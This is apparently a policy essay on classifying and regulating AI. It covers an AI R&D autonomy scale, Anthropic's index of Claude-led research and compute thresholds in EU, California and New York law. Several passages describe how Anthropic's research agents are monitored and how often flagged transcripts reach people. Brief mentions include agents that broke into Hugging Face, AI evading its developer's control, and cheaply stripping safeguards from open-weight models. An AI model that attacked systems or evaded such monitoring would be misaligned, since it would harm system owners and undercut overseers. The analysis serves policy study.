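A company can also grade how people and AI divide a particular job. Economists often study automation with O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty research tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each on this scale:

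| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives occasional help, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
| 5 | Works alone from start to finish, or nearly so |

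In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own research that used the scale. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, so a person still chooses the task and supervises the work even when Claude "leads" it.

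Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled a fifth of activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective".

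A bias in the rater could change the 26% figure considerably. If Claude wrongly rates one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, and 90% of the work is at these two levels, the true share at level 4 is about 19%. A constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so bias can't easily explain the rise since then unless level 3 work was rare in February or the rater has become more generous. The trend is therefore better evidence than the exact share, though outsiders should still check a sample of the ratings.

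The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The slowest step may also move elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code had become the constraint at Anthropic. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes grading AI systems by how much they speed up the labour in AI research, so a "3x AI" would make it three times as fast.

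METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic to measure the speed of its AI development from outside, and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people remained in control of the research. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

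The figure of 12 is much weaker evidence, because individual productivity is different from overall progress and people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that such questions rarely get well-calibrated answers. The estimate from test scores is more objective, though it still depends on how the index converts better results into points.

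### A profile of Anthropic's research agents

The agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform are a good case for applying Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, because the company has published unusually detailed figures about them. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August 2026. They may have used several models, so the profile describes a deployment rather than a single model.

**Autonomy: 3.** This grade rests mostly on evidence from the index, which shows that agents did most of many tasks while people set the work and approved the results, as grade 3 describes. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as oversight. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Each week, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts, or one or two in every 1,000, and sends the 50 most serious to people, who therefore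 see roughly one transcript in every one or two million by this route. Someone who thinks that only people can provide oversight might choose a higher grade.

**Efficacy: 3.** This score is mostly a judgement, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments don't fit these agents. The agents write software and do research, so their effects can be substantial and lasting. But an agent that changes code on a real computer isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out its suggestions, and doesn't handle physical objects. Treating its environment as the middle category gives 3, and treating it as the physical world gives 4. The three environments wouldn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, although attacks on computer systems are among the most important risks from agents in 2026.

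**Goal complexity** merits a grade of 4, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Agents that complete most of a research task from a general request must order and balance many smaller steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring complexity by how long a task takes people. METR's time horizons measure this, and Anthropic's recent models have long ones. A grade of 5 would require agents that set their own goals, but Anthropic reports no case of Claude finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without people.

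The agents get a **3 for generality**. They do many kinds of research and engineering, so a lower grade would be hard to defend. A 4 would require them to work in "the majority" of fields of human thought, which is difficult to judge because there is no agreed list of fields. The underlying models may be more general than the work Anthropic gives the agents shows.

The result is the same profile that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Yet the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in the six months to August 2026 alone. Either the earlier grades were too generous or the steps between grades are too wide to reflect a very large change. A regulator relying on the profile would have seen no reason to change any safeguard.

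### Tying safeguards to a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match each dimension to a kind of safeguard. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Agents with greater efficacy need stronger safety measures and an assessment of possible harm. Testers can easily check an agent with a simple goal, such as summarising a text, by comparing its summary with one a person wrote, but complex goals may require tools for examining a model's internal reasoning. An agent's generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough.

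These links are mostly sensible, but the dimensions interact. Full autonomy is much more worrying in an agent that controls a power station than in one that can only observe a simulation. Four dimensions with six grades each allow 1,296 profiles, too many for officials to write a rule for each. A simpler policy would set a few rules for dangerous combinations, for example by requiring human approval whenever an agent can take an irreversible action, whatever its other grades.

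Uneven abilities are a problem for rules based on a system's overall level, just as they are for rules based on a general test score. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A safeguard against chemical weapons should therefore depend on a test of chemistry.

A profile also leaves out a system's safeguards. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, but Claude Mythos 5 does not. Two agents built on these models could get the same four grades, although the one built on Mythos 5 would be much more useful to a criminal.

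Deployers can change an agent's profile without changing the model. Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer patients' questions, then lets it book appointments, gives it a memory of earlier conversations, and finally connects it to the system that sends out prescriptions. The weights are the same, but the agent now has more autonomy, more complex goals and the power to harm someone directly. Any profile the developer published on release would be out of date.

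Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regular reassessment of each deployment, and ask when an agent has changed enough to count as a different one. Regulators don't need to settle that question, because a rule could require a new assessment whenever a deployer adds a tool with irreversible effects or removes a human approval step. The developer would test the model's abilities in each dangerous field, which a deployer such as a clinic can't do. The clinic would record the tools and permissions it had granted, which the developer may not know. An inspector could check that record much more easily than a grade for goal complexity.

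Deployers could still evade such a rule by keeping a person in the process who approves everything without reading it. The agent would then be graded as having limited autonomy but receive almost none of the oversight that the grade implies. Inspectors could check how often the person refuses requests and how long each decision takes, or insert a few bad requests to see whether the person notices.

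Someone has to decide when a system has reached a level defined in a company's own rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks from her reading of METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. If the company that must pay for a safeguard also interprets the threshold, it has a reason to conclude that the evidence falls short. An outside body with access to the data could decide instead, but it would need the authority to enforce its decision.

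## How laws turn characteristics into thresholds

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on quantities that a company can calculate for itself, such as the compute it used to train a model or its annual revenue, rather than on grades of ability. A company that exceeds the threshold must meet requirements that its smaller rivals don't, such as testing for dangerous abilities.

### Three problems and the duties they support

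*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments should regulate the most capable models separately from other software because of three problems.

One problem is that models can have capabilities nobody expected. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers use more compute, but some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly in larger models. Sceptics reply that the jumps come from marking answers as either right or wrong, and that a test with partial credit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues respond that right or wrong is often what matters, as with whether a car crashes. Users also discover abilities after release, for example by connecting a model to new tools. This is a reason to require tests before release and again afterwards, perhaps every three months.

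Deploying a model safely is also difficult, even when the developer knows what it can do. Users keep finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and a request that is harmless from a company may be harmful from a propagandist. These problems are reasons to require developers to monitor how people use a model, report incidents and match the release to the risk. Anderljung and colleagues would let developers release a harmless model freely, but would limit a model with some dangerous uses to customers whose identity the developer has checked. If nobody can reduce a severe risk enough, the developer should not release the model.

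The remaining problem is proliferation. Copying or imitating a leading model costs far less than training one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting a Meta model to try to recreate ChatGPT, which was only a few months old. Proliferation is a reason to require developers to protect weights from theft and to assess the risks before publishing them.

The duties have different justifications, so a reader can accept some and reject others. Someone who thinks open-weight models help defenders may favour testing but oppose limits on release. But the problems make one another worse. For example, a dangerous ability that users discover late is much harder to deal with once the weights are public.

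Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to cover models that *could* be dangerous, because a developer has to start taking precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. They admit that this description is too vague to write into law. Some of them would rather cover any attempt to develop new and broad abilities, which doesn't require judging whether a model is dangerous. As one simple option, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute that would have cost nearly $100 million or more in 2023.

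### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such threshold. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for a program that screens job applicants but not for a spam filter. This worked badly for a model that other companies could build into thousands of products. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, and by the end of 2023 negotiators had added separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

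The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. As with "omni-use", people could disagree about how wide the range has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add the rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

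The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it, but isn't general-purpose because it can do only one task. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines had suggested 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10²³ came from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't think typical of the models the Act should cover.

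Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU's market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that rely on the model.

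The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example by presenting test results well below those of the leading models, but not by claiming that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the provider's duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

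The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy. The other criteria are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access.

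The annex combines properties of the technology, abilities of the model and facts about who uses it. That is sensible, since a weak model with a hundred million users may matter more than a strong one with few users. But the annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a company below 10²⁵ FLOP can't easily predict whether the Commission will designate its model.

The duties for systemic-risk models match the three problems fairly well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate their models and try to provoke bad behaviour, which addresses unexpected capabilities. They must reduce risks and report serious incidents, which addresses deployment. They must also protect the model and its hardware from theft, which addresses one route to proliferation. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties, but cybersecurity does little to protect weights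 that anyone may download.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the Act, kept the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP.

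### California and New York

American lawmakers chose a higher number. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. The law as he signed it relies on three definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model that a developer has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.
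- A **large frontier developer** is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.
- A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

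The incident also has to happen in one of a few ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

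| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the stricter rules | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Does the company's revenue affect its duties? | Not for classifying the model | Yes |
| Can a developer argue that its model is an exception? | Yes | No |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No |
| How does the law define the risk? | By broad kinds of harm | By numbers of victims, cost and cause |

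California's definition of risk is easier to apply than the EU's, but it leaves more out. Suppose criminals use a model to attack 1,000 companies separately, and each attack causes $2 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes close to the threshold. Discrimination and misinformation fall outside the definition for a similar reason, however much harm they do in total.

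The revenue threshold measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. Two companies could train identical models with 2×10²⁶ operations, and the one with $100 million in revenue would have fewer duties than the one with $1 billion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. It also argues that duties should suit the resources of the organisations that must carry them out. That is a good reason to give a small company help or extra time, but a weaker reason to excuse it from explaining how it would prevent a catastrophe.

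The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers partly by whether they had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought its scope close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline could matter a good deal when an attack involves agents that exchange thousands of messages a day.

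### A worked example

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter.

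A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about:

6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36% of California's. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. In California, the model wouldn't count as a frontier model, however rich its developer was. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta used almost the same amount of compute, about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, to train Llama 3 405B.

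The following table gives some other cases. The first two models are examples from the Commission's guidelines, and the others are hypothetical.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5×10²² | No | No | No |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3×10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9×10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
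| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6×10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model with 0.6 billion parameters passes the lowest threshold and the one with 3.8 billion doesn't, because the smaller model's developer trained it on about 11 times as much data. A threshold based only on the number of parameters would have ranked them the other way round.

A developer can check the result by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run in seconds, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If 20,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second, run at half that speed for 42 days, they perform about 3.6×10²⁵ operations. This method is more useful when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, because the formula overstates the compute if P includes all of them.

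The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that gives a range from 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer can't be sure whether the model is above or below the EU threshold. A company with a reason to avoid the threshold could choose assumptions that keep its estimate below it, though it has to document them.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which compute counts. If a developer generates 100 private examples for training and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts towards the EU total. Compute used for failed experiments and safety tests doesn't count. Neither does the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer then transfers to a smaller one (distillation). If a company trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and uses another 5×10²⁴ to distil it into a small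 model, the small model stays below the threshold, even though it may have many of the larger model's abilities.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Compute has a large advantage over tests of ability because a developer knows it before training begins, while tests have to wait until the model exists. Companies have to reserve chips and plan a training run in advance, so they can notify a regulator while there is still time to discuss precautions.

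Compute also tends to rise with ability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it the most suitable metric currently available for choosing which general-purpose models deserve further scrutiny. Compute doesn't have to measure danger accurately for this purpose, because a threshold only has to pick out the models that experts should test. It can be useful even if most of those models turn out to be harmless, though experts will then do some unnecessary testing.

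A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and that they do them only once or twice a year. Universities and small companies would know from their budgets alone that the rules didn't apply to them.

A data centre with 20,000 advanced chips is difficult to conceal, but counting the chips doesn't show whether they were used for six weeks to train one model or ten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU's rules nor the American order came with an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. For now, regulators mostly have to rely on companies' own records.

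The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below it, yet Kimi K2.5 is much more capable. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 under Annex XIII, but it would be relying on the model's abilities and reach rather than on the threshold.

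Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two ways that have become more important: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task, and using more compute each time the model answers a question. The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning towards the total. The compute used to answer questions is a gap in the law, since *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that they all apply only to training. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe how a developer could reach frontier abilities below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing or expanding existing models, or letting a model work for longer on each answer.

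GPT-5 shows how reinforcement learning can weaken the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model, because OpenAI had focused on improving a smaller model after its initial training. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate is right, a company could release its best model to date without that model meeting California's definition of a frontier model. GPT-5 would still have exceeded the EU threshold, which is ten times lower.

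Compute is an especially poor guide to the danger of modifying a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, and almost nobody would use that much to adapt a model. The rule rightly exempts a hospital that adjusts a model to its own records. But it can also exempt a company that removes an open-weight model's safeguards, which can take very little compute and may make the model much more dangerous.

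These objections are serious, but most of them apply to using compute alone. A regulator could first use compute to decide which models to test, then base the strictest duties on the test results. This would miss models trained with too little compute to be selected for testing, so officials would also need a power like the EU's to add a model based on its capabilities.

### Should the threshold rise or fall?

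Almost everyone agrees that a fixed number will go out of date, but there are good arguments for moving it in either direction. The compute used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with twice the compute of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used 50 times the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Many of them would be well behind the leaders, so the presumption that they match the most advanced models would often be false.

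Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. Suppose that training a model able to help a novice make a virus takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that the compute needed for the same result halves each year. In three years, training such a model would take 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls by a formula as newer models do better on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money in law for inflation.

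Whether a threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on what the law is for. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as they improve, while one meant to cover models that can do a particular kind of harm should fall as that ability takes fewer resources to develop, unless society's defences improve just as quickly. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the threshold to change over time. But a model that could help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when a better one comes out, so if the law follows only the frontier, the older model could lose its safeguards while it is still just as dangerous.

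A falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies, and leaving them out is one of the main advantages of using compute. Anderljung and colleagues also consider exempting any model that is expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. This would keep the rules focused on new abilities, but a model that is worse in general can still be better at chemistry.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those priorities should probably be reversed. No single number can account for both growing budgets and better methods, so clearer criteria for designating models would be more useful than a better number. By April, the Commission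 hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

### Features that do not change

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, propose avoiding outdated definitions by using features that stay the same. An octopus can change its colour and shape, but it always has one head, three hearts and eight limbs. They argue that an AI system likewise always has a decision model, data and an interface, whatever its developer does. They identify nine issues within these components for regulators to examine. They also think the EU Act may pay too little attention to systems outside its high-risk category, such as a consumer product that relies on biased data.

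This is a good way to organise an inspection. A regulator could assign data to one team and interfaces to another, and the division would still work after several generations of models. It is much less useful for deciding which systems need strict rules, because a spam filter has all three components too. The danger of an AI system usually comes from something that changes, such as its skill at hacking or the tools its owner has connected it to.

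Even stable components can be hard to separate. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found that most legal and technical standards take their definitions from the OECD and do not clearly separate a model from a system. They suggest that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the design of its calculations), while a system also includes an interface and any other components. This boundary can determine who is responsible. In China, for example, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because it found that the parts they had added to the underlying model had caused the chatbot's behaviour.

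### Classifying AI by its context of use

The OECD also has a framework that classifies AI systems in the setting where people use them. It has five dimensions: the people and environment a system affects, its economic context, its data and input, the AI model, and its task and output. The OECD gives virtual assistants, driverless vehicles and video recommendations for children as examples of systems whose benefits and risks differ so much that they need different policies.

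Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide who gets a mortgage, and a games company uses the same model to write dialogue for its characters. A compute threshold can't distinguish the two uses, because the model's training compute is the same in both. In the OECD's framework, they differ in almost everything except the model. The framework also covers simple systems. A company could train a hiring program with a tiny fraction of 10²³ FLOP and use it to reject thousands of people unfairly.

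The British government took a similar view and told existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). This is practical because a medical regulator, for example, already knows what can go wrong in a hospital. But a government that followed only this approach would have no regulator for dangers that don't belong to a particular sector. Criminals don't disclose the context in which they use a model, and the developer of a general model can't list every context in advance.

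According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that someone could fit to many machines, civilian or military. Using both approaches is more complicated than choosing one, but each covers cases that the other misses, because a regulator inspecting a model can't foresee all its uses and one inspecting a particular use can't redesign the model.

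The OECD's framework and the EU's law can both still miss what happens inside an AI company. The OECD's framework is for systems that people have deployed, and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider that intends to sell a model does have duties under EU law from the start of its main training run, but a model that a company kept for its own research might never be covered. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, and large developers have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so California's narrower law may be better suited to the events of 2026 in this respect.

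## AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society about as slowly as earlier powerful tools did. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They therefore think regulators should look mostly at how people use AI, and much less at how companies develop it.

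"AI as Normal Technology" offers the view in its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for policy. It predicts that transformative effects will take decades, and it recommends that governments strengthen society's defences instead of restricting access to the technology. It describes its prediction as the median outcome but attaches no probabilities to it. The paper leaves out military AI and makes no claim about what might follow the advanced but controllable AI it predicts.

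In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to the claim that a long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They remark that many readers find this almost tautological. Their prediction that these effects will take decades also requires evidence about how long the links take, since even a chain with many links could be completed quickly if each took a week.

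### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with the method | Knowledge that nobody has written down, and mistakes too costly to learn from quickly |
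| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to learn what it is good for and change their routines |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Changes to organisations, social norms and law |

The argument would apply even if AI systems sped up research without limit, because new methods would have no economic effect until someone built products with them and other people learned to use those products.

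AlphaZero and driverless cars illustrate how safety limits the pace of innovation. After a few hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could play chess better than any person. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed harder journeys and those journeys supplied better data. This took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let cars crash thousands of times for the software to learn from.

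Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 applications used to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

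Some of the limits are less firm than these examples suggest. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as evidence of slow adoption. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so the earlier low use was due partly to a badly designed menu and not only to slow-changing habits.

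### Generality and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Before machine learning, a programmer had to work out the logic for every task. Machine learning let the programmer collect examples instead. With a large language model, a user can often just describe the task, so building a translation program, for example, has become almost trivial.

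Narayanan and Kapoor argue that general methods have not removed the work of building products, so the top rung need not be a system that does everything without further work. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but the software around these models can run to about a million lines of code. Coding agents may weaken this example, since they can now write much of that software, though someone still has to decide what it should do.

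A system may be able to do a task without doing it reliably, a difference that Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and it doesn't catch them, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much work an AI agent saves. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of an insurer's claims correctly. One fails only on claims from abroad, so the insurer can send those to its staff. The other fails at random, so staff have to check every claim and the agent saves them little work. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately, because it has lagged behind accuracy.

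Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who follow test scores to overestimate AI's practical effects. A researcher can easily mark whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories, because each has a correct answer. Preparing a legal filing is harder to mark, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession much more. Narayanan and Kapoor consider trials in which professionals use a system in realistic conditions the only sure way to find out how useful it is.

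### Ability and power

Much of the literature on superintelligence (AI far beyond human intelligence) assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system would be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates a system's ability to do tasks with its power to change the world. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but much more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable.

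Narayanan and Kapoor see two ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Society can stop a capable system from acquiring great power, or it can ensure that a powerful system does what people want. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that the first is possible, so they work on the second, which they call alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first. They expect people to control AI systems with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. They do not want a person to approve every step, because that person would either cancel the benefits of automation or approve steps without properly checking them.

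They also doubt that AI will outclass people at the tasks that would bring the most power. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, perhaps aided by simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion against self-interest, so a chatbot that talked people into giving money to charity would not refute it, since people often do that willingly.

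The distinction between ability and power is sound, since a brilliant system with no access to anything is harmless. But in a computer network, power depends largely on permissions, and hacking is the ability to act without permission. A system that is good enough at hacking can therefore turn ability into power by itself. For this skill, limiting a system's ability and limiting its power are not fully separate ways to prevent a catastrophe.

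### What the figures for 2026 show

Using AI occasionally is different from depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They say people often confuse deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which takes much longer.

Newer data mostly fit the prediction that AI will spread slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in less than five years. That seems faster than the spread of electric motors through factories, but the measures differ. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one minor task the same as a firm that has reorganised itself around AI, whereas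 a motor counted only if it was driving machines.

Software is a good place to look for fast effects of AI, because programmers adopted it early and can distribute their work instantly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Much of the gain disappeared at each step towards the user, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. The comparison is imperfect, since a release may contain more or better features than before, and people have limited time to try new programs, even good ones.

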